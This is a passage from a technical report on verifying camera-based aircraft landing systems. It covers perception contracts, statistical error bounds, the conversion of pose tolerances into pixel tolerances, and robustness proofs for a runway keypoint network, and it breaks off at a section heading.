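With this controller, a constant 5-metre bias briefly pushes the aircraft 5.6 metres off its path. An error that stays within 5 metres but changes sign every 3.8 seconds, in time with the aircraft's own oscillation, can build the displacement up to 6.4 metres. (The same error moves the one-line aircraft by less than a metre.) To keep the displacement within 5 metres, the allowed error would have to drop to 3.9 metres.

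The extra 1.4 metres are flight technical error, which the budget treated as independent of the camera and gave its own fixed share. But a disturbed image also makes the autopilot follow the path less closely, and only an analysis of the whole loop can show by how much.

### Perception contracts

A single bound such as 5 metres also ignores the fact that a camera's errors vary with distance and light. A perception contract is a bound on perception error, as a function of the aircraft's true state, that suffices to prove the whole system safe. Write o(x, env) for the output of the perception software when the aircraft is in state x and the lighting and weather are env. The contract M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of permitted outputs. If R is the region in which the aircraft must stay, the contract has to meet two conditions:

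- **Conformance:** for every state x and every environment under consideration, o(x, env) lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** if perception could return any value in M(x) at every step, the aircraft would still stay in R.

Conformance involves only the camera and its software, and correctness involves only the controller and the aircraft's motion. Conformance is also a robustness specification in the sense of this report's first section. Its input set is all images taken from state x in those environments.

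In the contracts of Li and colleagues, M(x) is a ball whose centre and radius both depend on x, and the centre need not be the true state. If a network regularly estimates the aircraft's position 2 metres too far left at some distance, the centre shifts left by 2 metres, and the safety analysis propagates that bias along the approach. This handles steady errors better than a symmetric tolerance, which has to widen on both sides to include them.

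Li and colleagues prove that the real aircraft stays in R if both conditions hold and the states checked for conformance include every state it can reach. The correctness analysis covers the real aircraft's starting state. Perception returns a value in M(x) because of conformance, and the analysis covers every such value, so it also covers the next state. The same argument applies at each later step.

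We can choose where to check conformance without first knowing exactly where the aircraft can go, which is what the proof is meant to establish. Li and colleagues answer that a very crude outer estimate of the reachable states is enough to start with. In fact, it is enough to check conformance throughout R. While the aircraft is in R, conformance applies, and correctness then keeps the next state in R too, so the aircraft never reaches an unchecked state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) builds this into its definition, which requires that from any state in a safe region, any permitted output leads to another state in the same region. The one-line model meets this requirement for the strip within 5 metres of the centreline. At the right-hand edge, where y = 5, the estimate cannot fall below zero, so the autopilot never steers further right.

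A contract at least makes the assumption about perception explicit. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems, found that safety claims often leave this assumption unstated.

### Searching for a contract that works

A wide contract is easy to conform to but hard to prove safe, and a narrow one is the reverse. In bad enough light, no contract may satisfy both conditions. Li and colleagues' algorithm, DaRePC, therefore searches for the lighting conditions as well as the contract. It begins with a range of starting states, a range of environments, and one nominal environment in which at least one landing succeeds. It then works as follows:

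1. Draw random states and environments, run the perception software on each, and fit the contract. One regression gives the centre of M(x), and another gives a radius large enough to include a chosen share of the outputs.
2. Take a set of starting states and compute the reachable set at each moment of the approach, allowing perception to return anything in M(x).
3. If the reachable set is always inside R, accept these starting states and go on to the next set.
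4. If at some moment it is entirely outside R, stop and report a counterexample.
5. If it is partly outside, split the starting states in two, discard environments in which the estimates are far from the truth, fit a new contract and go back to step 2.

If no starting states remain, the algorithm returns the contract and the surviving environments. Li and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, the algorithm always ends with either a contract or a counterexample. The main ones are that the contract converges to the software's actual output as the set of environments shrinks to the nominal one, and that the aircraft meets or violates the requirement by some margin.

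The algorithm does not recheck starting states that it accepted under an earlier contract. This is safe if every new contract fits inside the previous one. Li and colleagues compared the contracts after zero, three and six rounds of refinement and found that they were nested, but the regression does not guarantee this.

The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over n independent samples is likely to be from the true average:

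n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap, and δ is the chance that the gap exceeds it. For ε of one percentage point and δ of 0.1%, n is about 34,500.

### The landing study

Li and colleagues applied DaRePC to an automatic landing system developed with industry partners. They simulated the aircraft but used the actual perception code. A U-Net, a network that produces an output for every pixel, locates keypoints on the runway, and PnP turns them into a pose. The aircraft follows a 3-degree path from 2.3 kilometres out, and R is a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. If the aircraft leaves a box, it must break off the approach. The two environment parameters are the strength of the ambient light and the angle of the sun relative to the runway.

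For a starting region 10 metres long, 10 wide and 4 high, the algorithm found a contract after 12 rounds of refinement. The target was 90% conformance, averaged over states and lighting. To allow for the one-point gap, the contract had to contain at least 91% of the sampled outputs. It contained 92.4% of about 40,000 samples.

Whether a condition survived depended on both ambient light and sun angle. Perception was poor when the ambient light was below 0.6 or above 1.15, on a scale where 1.0 is nominal. It was also poor in nearly nominal light with the sun between about 14 and 23 degrees, because glare washed out the runway. At the same sun angles, however, it worked well in ambient light between 0.4 and 0.6, because the sun made up for the dimness. An operating limit that only set a minimum and maximum brightness would have admitted the conditions with glare and excluded some usable ones.

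Li and colleagues then simulated 30 landings with random starts and random lighting from the accepted set, and all 30 stayed within R. In the rejected lighting, 8 of 10 landings left R. For a second starting region, with heights from 100 to 140 metres instead of 118 to 122, the algorithm returned a combination of starting states and lighting as a counterexample, and all 30 landings simulated from it failed.

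The approach speed was only 10 metres a second, which gave the controller nearly four minutes to correct errors. An airliner at 70 metres a second covers the same distance in 33 seconds. The results are therefore better evidence for the method than for any particular tolerance for a larger aircraft.

### What 90% conformance is worth

The proof requires every output to lie in M(x), and the study established this for about nine in ten outputs. Along the 30 simulated landings the share was higher, at 98.6%, but each landing produced about 1,000 estimates, of which about 14 on average were outside the contract. If these were spread at all evenly across the landings, the proof applied to none of them. One landing left the computed reachable set, which the proof was meant to rule out, although it stayed within R. The landings were probably safe because the loop damps brief errors, but the proof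 does not account for this damping.

An average can also hide a small region where perception always fails. The patch of glare covers about 3% of the study's lighting range. If a patch of that size lay within the accepted conditions and every estimate there broke the contract, average conformance would drop by only about 3 points, but perception would fail on every frame of a landing in that light.

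The percentages are also far from the one-in-a-million limit on missed touchdowns. If each landing uses 1,000 estimates, adding their violation rates guarantees that fewer than one landing in a million contains a violation only if the rate per estimate is below one in a billion. Many violations would be harmless, but the contract does not identify which. Thirty successes in 30 simulations add little evidence, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence.

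DaRePC also has a smaller statistical problem. It fits the contract to the same samples on which it measures conformance, but Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a contract fixed before the samples are drawn. With 40,000 samples and a simple regression, the effect is probably small, and measuring conformance on a fresh set of samples would remove it.

Miao and colleagues inverted a learned contract to correct camera estimates in simulated cruise control, which prevented 33 of 45 safety violations. They attribute the other 12 to states and estimates that did not conform to the contract.

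A designer could instead prove conformance. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) derives a guaranteed limit on pose error from the camera's geometry, provided that the target is flat, its shape is known and pixel noise is limited. NNLander-VeriF, covered in the section on accuracy over a range of aircraft positions, also models the camera mathematically. Without a proof, a designer has to make the statistics more relevant to a whole landing.

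### Statistics for whole approaches and new conditions

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, set a failure rate per run instead of per estimate. They divide the states into regions and record the largest perception error in each region during each complete run. Conformal prediction, which sets limits by ranking past errors, then gives a bound for each region that a new run will stay within with a chosen probability. The permitted failure rates of the regions add up to the permitted rate for the whole run. An ordinary worst-case reachability analysis uses these bounds, and its result holds with the same overall probability.

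This fixes the mismatch between frames and landings. If the bounds hold with 95% probability, every estimate is within them in at least 95% of runs, so the proof covers those runs completely. The errors within a run do not have to be independent, which matters because errors like Daedalean's persist from frame to frame.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on two small problems that did not involve landing. In one, a camera tracks a weak car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. With seven regions, 95.2% of 2,000 test runs stayed within the error bounds, and the reachable sets were about a fifth smaller than with the best bounds that depended on time instead of state. The analysis took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the time-based bounds.

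Conformal prediction needs at least 1/α − 1 runs to give any finite bound at a failure rate α, so a rate of one in a million would take about a million runs. Dividing that rate equally among seven regions would raise the number to about seven million. A simulator could produce that many landings, but the guarantee would then apply only to the simulator's images, and only to runs that resemble the calibration runs.

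*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses changes in the images. It points out that earlier work on contracts had not studied conditions that differ from those in the original data. The method first estimates a range for the probability of each perception error and computes the lowest probability of safety that these ranges allow. It then uses data from a new environment to compute how likely the new error probabilities are to fall within the old ranges. The result is a nested statement, such as "with 90% confidence, at least 99% of runs are safe".

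In practice they use the median confidence across states, because states with few data points would otherwise lower the overall value. This is risky for a landing, since the median can be high even if the model no longer fits the last 200 metres of the approach, where there is least time to recover. Their formal guarantee for new environments relies on the lowest confidence of any state, which is more cautious.

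Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that a perception contract gives no estimate of the danger when perception violates it, and they compute a probability of failure instead. One of their examples is TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's sideways offset and heading. It put the heading in the correct category in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They therefore build a separate error model for each lighting condition and combine these models to bound the probability of failure when the light changes in an unpredictable order.

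Their models draw a new error at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and lighting. A network that is wrong at random half the time would have the same error table as one that is wrong throughout every second approach. In the one-line model, the random errors mostly average out, but the persistent ones pass through in full. A designer would have to add error persistence to the state before using such a model for landing.

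### Working back from the requirement

DaRePC starts from the errors that perception makes and checks whether the aircraft can tolerate them. One can also start from the requirement and determine, without a network, how much error it allows.

In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues tested how much state error a landing controller could tolerate. They simulated a Beechcraft Baron, a light twin-engined aircraft, on the last 800 metres of an approach to Ann Arbor. The requirements were limits on forward, sideways and vertical speed, distance from the centreline, and height. They gave the controller the true state plus artificial noise in one variable at a time, and increased the noise until the search tool Breach found a violation.

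| Variable | Largest error for which Breach found no violation |
|---|---|
| Sideways position | ±6.5 m |
| Distance to the runway | ±15% of the distance |
| Height above touchdown | ±16% of the height |
| Roll | ±2° |
| Heading | ±2.5° |
| Pitch | ±6° |

The sideways figure of ±6.5 metres is close to the 5 metres from the budget, but for a different reason. The limit most at risk was the one on sideways speed, about 1.5 metres a second, because the autopilot steers in response to the noise. A budget in metres can therefore miss the requirement that fails first. The limit on sideways position is so loose, allowing 106 metres at the threshold, that the ±6.5 metres do not show that the wheels would touch down on the runway.

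These figures probably also overstate the allowed error. Breach tried only five noise samples for each bound, and errors in several variables at once could do more damage than any of them alone. Shoouri and colleagues also tested starting the aircraft off the ideal path. With perfect measurements, it coped with sideways offsets of up to about 6 metres on one side and 7 on the other. With the vision system in the loop, these limits fell to 4 and 6 metres, although the vision system's average sideways error was only 0.3 metres on a normal approach. An error that is harmless on the ideal path can therefore still reduce the starting offset that the aircraft can handle.

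Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derive the tolerance exactly for a taxiing aircraft that uses TaxiNet. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction. They divide position and heading into intervals, so that the controller and the aircraft's motion form a system with finitely many states, and they let perception return any estimate. An algorithm marks the states that violate these limits and works backwards to find every sequence of estimates that could lead to one. The remaining sequences define the weakest assumption, which a perception system meets if and only if the aircraft is safe with it. A contract from DaRePC, by contrast, is sufficient for safety but may forbid harmless errors.

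The result can allow large errors. When the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to one side of the centreline and pointing further away from it, perception is allowed to report a position near the centre, an error of up to about 10 metres, if the heading estimate is in the right interval. It is also allowed to report a roughly straight heading if the position estimate is in the right interval. In both cases the controller turns the aircraft back, which is all that safety requires at that moment. A tolerance based only on the size of the error would have to forbid most of these estimates.

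The one-line model shows the same thing. For the aircraft to stay within 15 metres of the centreline, the estimate only needs the correct sign when the aircraft reaches the edge. With a camera that takes six images a second, the sign would have to be correct slightly earlier. The aircraft could still wander from one edge to the other, so the weakest assumption is only useful if the requirement includes everything that matters.

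Păsăreanu and colleagues also generated a stricter version that refers only to the estimates, because the true state is not available in flight. This version could serve as a runtime monitor (covered in the section on rejecting bad estimates). Using error rates measured on 11,108 images, they found that the probability of breaking it approaches 1 as the aircraft taxis for longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

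The finest grid tested had 303 possible outputs, and the computation took 82 seconds. A landing pose has six numbers, and dividing each into 100 intervals would give a trillion outputs. This method can't compute an exact answer at that scale without much coarser groupings. For landing, the practical choice is a simpler region of permitted pose errors, such as a box or polytope at each distance, that a reachability analysis has shown to be safe.

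## Converting a pose tolerance into pixel tolerances

To convert a limit in metres into one in pixels, a designer must know how far the estimated position moves when a keypoint moves by one pixel. This depends on the camera, the runway, the distance, and whether other sensors supply the aircraft's orientation.

### A worked example

Suppose the camera has a focal length f = 2,000 pixels, and the aircraft is on the centreline, D = 2,000 metres from the threshold. The runway is L = 2,500 metres long and W = 45 metres wide. On a 3-degree path that crosses the threshold at 15 metres, the aircraft is about 120 metres up. The near end of the runway is then 45 pixels wide in the image, and the far end is 20 pixels wide.

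If the aircraft moves y metres to the right without turning, the midpoint of the near end moves left in the image by f·y/D, or 1 pixel per metre. The midpoint of the far end moves by f·y/(D + L), or 0.44 pixels per metre. If another sensor provides the heading, the 5-metre allowance for disturbed images becomes a 5-pixel limit on the near end.

With the heading unknown, the near end alone isn't enough. Turning the camera by 0.1 degrees moves the whole runway sideways by 3.5 pixels, and from one end this looks just like a sideways movement of the aircraft. But a turn moves both ends equally, so the horizontal gap between the two midpoints hardly changes. A sideways movement changes the gap by

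f·y/D − f·y/(D + L) = f·L·y / (D(D + L))

or 0.56 pixels per metre. The 5-metre allowance becomes a limit of 2.8 pixels on the change in the gap, measured from the network's own output on the seed image. Measured from the true keypoints, the tolerance was 9 metres, which gives 5 pixels.

The distance estimate depends mainly on the runway's apparent width, f·W/D. At 2,000 metres, measuring that width one pixel too narrow makes the estimated distance about 44 metres too long.

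| | At 2,000 m | At 500 m |
|---|---|---|
| Change in gap per metre sideways (heading unknown) | 0.56 px | 3.3 px |
| Shift of near end per metre sideways (heading known) | 1 px | 4 px |
| 5 m as a limit on the gap | 2.8 px | 16.7 px |
| 5 m as a limit on the near end | 5 px | 20 px |
| Width of the near end | 45 px | 180 px |
| Distance error per pixel of width | 44 m | 2.8 m |

If a specification sets the same pixel tolerance for the whole approach, it has to use the value for the longest distance, which is six times stricter than necessary at 500 metres. Letting the allowance grow with distance, as suggested earlier, helps a little. At a distance of 2,000 metres, the allowance would be 8.3 metres, or 4.6 pixels on the gap.

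The pixel limits are also proportional to the focal length. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a camera with a focal length of about 7,400 pixels, which would make every pixel limit in the table nearly four times as large.

The conversion must also change when the landmarks change. In the flight tests reported in *Vision System Measuring the Position of an Aircraft*, the distance calculation worked only while the entire runway was in the frame. Shoouri and colleagues switch from the corners to the aiming-point markings for the last 20 metres before the runway, and these markings have different sensitivities.

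### What low resolution costs

Boeing shrinks its images for the network that Kouvaros and colleagues analysed, so one heatmap cell covers about 36 original pixels. If the original camera had the 2,000-pixel focal length assumed here, a one-cell change in the gap would correspond to a lateral offset of 64 metres at a distance of 2,000 metres, and 11 metres at 500 metres. At 2,000 metres, the near end of the runway would be little more than one cell wide.

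Even a perfect network would have this problem, because argmax rounds each keypoint to the centre of a cell. Each end can be wrong by half a cell, and the gap between them by a whole cell. In this geometry, an error of one cell corresponds to less than 5 metres only within about 250 metres of the threshold. Further out, a tolerance of one cell is too loose, so the only usable stability specification is Kouvaros and colleagues' rule that no keypoint may move at all. That rule does not reduce the rounding error.

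Cropping avoids most of the loss. For the runway in the example, each pixel of Daedalean's 128 × 128 crop would cover between 1 and 1.6 original pixels.

### The general method

Hand calculation becomes awkward with four corners and six pose numbers, and a designer may have many more keypoints. Luo and colleagues use sensitivity analysis, which finds how the solution of an optimisation problem changes when its data change slightly.

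Let ξ stand for the six pose numbers, v for the list of keypoint coordinates, and G(ξ, v) for the sum of squares that PnP minimises. At the solution, the slope of G with respect to each pose number is zero. If the keypoints move by a small δv, the pose has to move by a δξ that keeps these slopes at zero:

G_ξξ δξ + G_ξv δv = 0

Here G_ξξ is the 6 × 6 matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pose, and G_ξv holds the mixed derivatives. If G_ξξ is invertible, then

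δξ = M δv, where M = −G_ξξ⁻¹ G_ξv

Each entry of M gives the change in one pose number per pixel of movement in one keypoint coordinate. For four corners, M has 6 rows and 8 columns.

Now write the pose tolerance as a list of linear inequalities, P δξ ≤ b. Substituting M gives

P M δv ≤ b

which is a list of linear inequalities on the keypoint errors. They describe a polytope, and any keypoint error inside it keeps the pose within tolerance as far as the linear map is accurate. Limits in both directions on all six pose numbers give 12 inequalities. For landing, the limits apply to the camera's position in runway coordinates, c = −Rᵀt, so the designer has to insert one more matrix, containing the derivatives of c with respect to the pose.

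### All four corners of the example

Applied to the example, this method finds an effect that the gap calculation left out. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sideways errors of the near and far midpoints. Let t₁ and t₂ be the tilt errors of the two ends, each defined as half the difference between the downward errors of the right and left corners. For small angles, the 5-metre sideways limit becomes

|1.8 (s₁ − s₂) + 4.5 t₁ + 2.0 t₂| ≤ 5

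The first term is the gap again, since 1/0.56 is 1.8. The other two terms come from roll. When the camera rolls, the far end shifts sideways relative to the near end, just as it does when the aircraft is off the centreline. To distinguish roll from a sideways offset, PnP has to estimate the roll from the tilt of two lines only 45 and 20 pixels wide.

If each corner can be wrong by one pixel both horizontally and vertically, the horizontal errors can shift the position estimate by up to 3.6 metres. The vertical errors can make the roll estimate wrong by 3.1 degrees, which adds another 6.4 metres, for a total of 10 metres. Keeping the error within 5 metres therefore requires corners accurate to about half a pixel. If the roll were known, the limit would be 1.4 pixels.

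Height is about as sensitive, with the same one-pixel errors shifting the estimate by 12.5 metres. Most of this error comes from the apparent width, because a runway that looks too narrow seems further away, and an aircraft that is further away must be higher to see it at the same angle. To meet the 6-metre height limit from the earlier budget, the corners would again have to be accurate to about half a pixel. The 110-metre distance limit is looser and allows errors of 1.1 pixels.

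These figures give every corner the same tolerance, which is not the best division; the next section covers better ones. They still show that an average corner error of half a pixel can be less reassuring than it sounds, because in this example half-pixel errors in the worst combination of directions use up the whole allowance.

Adding keypoints reduces pose error less when every keypoint can be wrong at once than when their errors are independent. Bruvik and colleagues computed bounds on pose error for a simulated approach, and going from 4 keypoints to 30 reduced the bound on distance error from over 400 metres to under 26. Their calculation assumes that at most one keypoint has a gross error and that ordinary errors are independent, so many of them cancel. Under a robustness specification that lets every keypoint reach its limit, the errors need not cancel. Doubling the number of keypoints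 at the same places halves the influence of each, but twice as many can be wrong in the same direction, so the worst-case pose error stays the same.

### When the linear map misleads

The linear map M is exact only for infinitely small errors. In the example, M converts the 110-metre distance limit into 2.475 pixels of runway width. But if the runway looks 2.475 pixels too narrow, solving width = f·W/D for D gives a distance error of 116 metres, so the correct limit is 2.35 pixels. If the runway looks 10 pixels too narrow, M gives a distance error of 444 metres, but the true error is 571 metres.

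This gets worse in nearly degenerate views, where two different changes of pose have almost the same effect on the image. G_ξξ is then close to singular and its inverse contains very large entries, so small pixel errors cause large pose errors, and M can change quickly from one pose to the next. Bruvik and colleagues give the example of a head-on approach, where moving along the track and pitching the nose have nearly the same effect on the keypoints. The gap calculation has a similar weakness at long range, since a metre of lateral offset at 6 kilometres changes the gap by only 0.1 pixels.

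Theau and Ducoffe also warn of poor conditioning when the keypoints lie in one plane, as runway corners do. Even with true corners, they found a median error of 70 metres, or 2.2%, which suggests a typical distance of about 3 kilometres. At that range, with the sample camera from the LARD 2.0 dataset and a 30-metre runway, a 70-metre error changes the runway's width in the image by only a fifth of a pixel. Rounding in the corner labels could be enough to explain the error.

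Sensitivity analysis also assumes that the solver finds the minimum. Theau and Ducoffe compared a standard iterative solver with BPnP, a differentiable version. With true corners, their median errors differed by 0.3 metres. With corners from the network, BPnP's median error was 37 metres larger, and its mean relative error rose to 58.6% because of a few very bad results. A designer should therefore test the conversion with the solver the aircraft will use.

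The polytope can also include errors far too large for the linear map. With eight corner coordinates and only six pose numbers, some combinations of errors have no effect on the pose in the linear model. In the example, tilt errors of 9 pixels at the far end and −4 at the near end cancel exactly in the sideways limit. These errors would tilt the far end by about 40 degrees in the image, yet the linear map predicts no change in pose. With 23 keypoints, at least 40 independent combinations have this property. The specification therefore needs a separate cap on each keypoint's error, small enough to keep the map reasonably accurate.

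### Checking the map by sampling

Luo and colleagues tested how often the pixel limits from the linear map allow an unacceptable pose. They used 23 keypoints on each parked airliner and a base tolerance of 10 degrees for each rotation, 4 metres along two axes and 20 metres along the third. For each of 3,000 images, they converted this tolerance into a horizontal and a vertical limit for every keypoint. They then moved each keypoint by its full limit both horizontally and vertically, choosing the signs at random, and ran PnP on the moved keypoints. They repeated this 5,000 times per image, giving 15 million samples in total.

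They also used a scaling factor κ to shrink the polytope, so that κ = 1.5 reduces the pixel limits to about two thirds. The table shows the share of samples in which the pose stayed within tolerance:

| Scaling factor κ | Half the base tolerance | Base tolerance | 1.5 times | Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 99.90% | 99.66% | 98.83% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 99.9993% | 99.989% | 99.989% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9999% |

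If the linear map were exact, every entry would be 100%. Failures become more common as the tolerance grows, as expected from a linear approximation. A landing tolerance of a few metres at 2 kilometres is fairly tight, which is encouraging, but the runway view is less favourable than an image in which keypoints cover a whole aircraft.

The high percentages do not prove that the conversion is safe. The 23 keypoints have 46 coordinates, which gives 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion, combinations of signs for each image, and the test covered 5,000. The worst case may not be among the 70 trillion, because a nonlinear function can reach its maximum inside the permitted region rather than at a corner.

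Random signs are also unlikely to come close to the worst case, because most of the errors cancel. If all 46 coordinates contributed equally to a pose number, a typical sample would produce only about 15% of the largest error that the linear map allows. For each pose number, a better test would move every keypoint in the direction that M predicts is most harmful, then repeat with all the signs reversed. This takes 12 runs of PnP per image instead of 5,000. It would not prove robustness, but it would test the cases most likely to fail.

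The results also combine all the images. About 15,000 samples failed at the base tolerance with κ = 1, which would be about five per image if they were spread evenly. If most came from a few nearly degenerate views, the conversion would be unreliable for those views, and an aircraft on approach may have the same view for many seconds.

### What a safety factor buys

Raising κ from 1 to 1.5 reduced failures at the base tolerance from about one in 1,000 samples to seven in a million, but it made the specification much harder to prove. Luo and colleagues ran a verification tool on images with objects added beside the aircraft. With two altered copies per seed image, the share of cases it could prove fell from 55.0% to 16.9%.

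The pixel limits depend only on the ratio of the pose tolerance to κ. Raising κ from 1 to 1.5 and multiplying the base tolerance by 1.5 therefore leaves the limits unchanged, and the tool proved almost the same share of cases, 55.6%. The entries on the table's diagonal all have the same pixel limits, so they also show how large the errors are. About 1,000 samples in a million exceeded the base tolerance, 113 exceeded 1.5 times that tolerance, and about one exceeded twice that tolerance.

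A safety factor covers moderate linearisation errors, but sampling can't show that any particular factor is large enough for all of them. Luo and Liu check the polytope directly, but they use the same linear map, and their soundness proof applies only to the keypoints. The step from keypoints to pose is still an approximation in both methods.

### Replacing the approximation with a bound

For a proof in metres, the designer needs a guaranteed bound on the pose. Theau and Ducoffe argue that, away from degenerate views, some finite constant limits how fast the pose can change with the keypoints. They do not calculate this constant, so the designer can't use it to set a tolerance.

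Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation*, assume that each true keypoint lies within r pixels of the detected one, horizontally and vertically. Multiplying these limits by the keypoint's depth gives four inequalities per keypoint that are linear in R and t, without linearising the projection. The set of poses that satisfy all of them is still hard to describe, because R has to be a rotation. Their method, SLUE, uses convex optimisation to find an ellipsoid guaranteed to contain the whole set. A quick version gives a larger ellipsoid, and more computation makes it smaller.

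An ellipsoid suits a runway well because it can be long in the approach direction, where errors are large, and narrow across it. The spherical bounds in earlier work must be equally wide in every direction.

SLUE was designed to bound the true pose around an estimate, but a designer could adapt it to check pixel tolerances against a pose tolerance. Suppose verification has shown that every detected keypoint is within r pixels of the truth, and that the aircraft accepts a pose only if the keypoints projected from it fall within q pixels of the detected ones. Every accepted pose then projects to within r + q pixels of the true keypoints. SLUE can enclose all such poses in an ellipsoid centred on the true pose. If the ellipsoid fits inside the pose tolerance, every accepted pose is proved to be within tolerance. If it doesn't, the designer reduces r or q and tries again.

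In their own application, Shaikewitz and colleagues get the limits on keypoint error from statistics, so each limit holds only with some probability. With ten keypoints at 90% each, the guarantee for all ten together can fall to zero if nothing is known about how the errors are related. A robustness proof avoids this problem because its pixel limits hold for every image in the input set. Their method has been tested on household objects and a drone, so it is still unknown how tight the ellipsoid would be for a distant runway.

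### Using heading, pitch and roll from other sensors

If PnP takes the orientation from the aircraft's inertial sensors, it has only three position numbers left to estimate. The table gives the largest position error in the example when every corner can be wrong by one pixel in each direction:

| | Orientation from the camera | Orientation known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways, at 2,000 m | 10.0 m | 1.2 m |
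| Height, at 2,000 m | 12.5 m | 5.0 m |
| Sideways, at 500 m | 1.1 m | 0.3 m |
| Height, at 500 m | 1.1 m | 0.8 m |

Bruvik and colleagues found a similar improvement. Their bounds are protection levels, which hold with a specified probability even if one keypoint has an undetected gross error. With orientation estimated from the image, the bounds at 2 kilometres were over 700 metres along the track and between 24 and 52 metres sideways and in height. With orientation supplied, they fell to under 140 metres along the track, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres in height.

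Both sets of figures treat the supplied orientation as exact, which no sensor can achieve. In the example at 2,000 metres, an error of 0.1 degrees in each angle has these effects:

- **Roll:** 0.2 metres sideways.
- **Heading:** 4.2 metres sideways.
- **Pitch:** 8.4 metres in height.

Roll is therefore the obvious angle to take from the inertial sensors. Doing so removes the largest part of the sideways error, and even a one-degree error in the measured roll adds only 2.1 metres. Heading and pitch must be measured more accurately. A heading error of 0.1 degrees uses up most of the 5-metre allowance, and a pitch error of the same size exceeds the 6 metres allowed for height. The same errors have less effect closer to the runway, about 1 metre sideways and 1.3 metres in height at 500 metres.

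The designer accounts for heading and roll errors by subtracting their worst effect from the pose tolerance before calculating the pixel limits. If heading is accurate to 0.03 degrees and roll to 0.1 degrees, the worst effect is 1.5 metres, which leaves 3.5 metres of the 5-metre tolerance. Each corner can then be off by up to 2.9 pixels, compared with half a pixel when the orientation has to be estimated from the camera image.

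The heading error has to include the camera's mounting error, because the inertial sensors measure the direction of the aircraft, not of the camera. In two flights in *Vision System Measuring the Position of an Aircraft*, the sideways deviation measured by the camera drifted from one side of the satellite measurement to the other. The paper attributes this to the camera being out of line with the aircraft's axis, or to the aircraft flying at an angle to its track. The effect is larger at long distances. When PnP estimates the heading from the image, a fixed mounting error does not affect the position estimate.

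Some designs don't calculate a separate pose. Inside GNSS's *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* describes a system that feeds the direction from the camera to each runway landmark straight into a Kalman filter, together with the inertial data. The filter weighs each measurement by its expected error, so the designer doesn't have to choose between the camera's heading and the inertial one. But the matrix M no longer describes the conversion, because the effect of a pixel error depends on the weight the filter gives the camera at that moment, and errors from earlier images remain in the estimate. Setting a pixel tolerance for such a system therefore requires analyzing a whole sequence of images.

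When PnP uses inertial heading and a later filter combines the PnP position with the same inertial data, the filter's two inputs share the heading error. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* describes feeding the camera's position into the filter as an independent measurement, which is appropriate only if PnP estimated the orientation from the image. Otherwise the filter will underestimate the uncertainty of its result, and a heading error that the pixel tolerance was meant to allow for can have a larger effect than the designer calculated.

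## Setting a separate tolerance for each keypoint

The first studies to verify keypoint networks for aircraft set a separate limit for each keypoint because the available tools could not check limits that link several keypoints. The strictest limit is zero, which allows no keypoint to move.

### No movement at all

The Boeing network that Kouvaros and colleagues analysed is a U-Net with 75 layers and about 2 million parameters. It takes 112 × 112 greyscale images, and its sixteen keypoints are the four runway corners, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. If x₀ is the seed image, the specification is

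keypointᵢ(x) = keypointᵢ(x₀) for every x in the input set and every i from 1 to 16

Their tool, Venus, bounds the output of every unit in the network. Where the bounds don't settle the question, it splits the problem according to whether a ReLU unit is on or off, and passes what remains to an optimisation solver. They ran it on 20 randomly chosen images, with a limit of three hours for each problem:

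| Disturbance | Size | Proved | Counterexample found | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.0005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| White noise | 10⁻¹³ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 10⁻³ | 0 | 8 | 12 |

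Noise is much harder to withstand and to analyse than a change in brightness. A brightness change adds the same number to every pixel, while noise lets each of the 12,544 pixels change independently. The network passed on 16 of the 20 images with a brightness change of 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. With noise of 0.001, about a quarter of one step, the tool could not prove any of the 20 cases. In eight it found an image on which a keypoint moved, and the other 12 are undecided.

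The proofs at 10⁻⁸ cover almost no change that a camera could record. Each pixel of the small image represents nearly 1,000 pixels of the original. If downscaling averages these, changing one original pixel by one brightness level changes the small image by about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is 400 times what the proofs cover.

Kouvaros and colleagues also confined the noise to the areas around the keypoints, to represent a scene that is only partly unclear. With noise of 0.01, the network passed the robustness check for every image when these areas had size 2, and for none when they had size 64.

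Many of the counterexamples look identical to the original photograph, and Kouvaros and colleagues conclude that the network is likely to cause errors in the pose estimate in service. They don't report how far the keypoints moved, so it is unclear whether the errors would matter for a landing.

### Why zero is too strict and one cell too coarse

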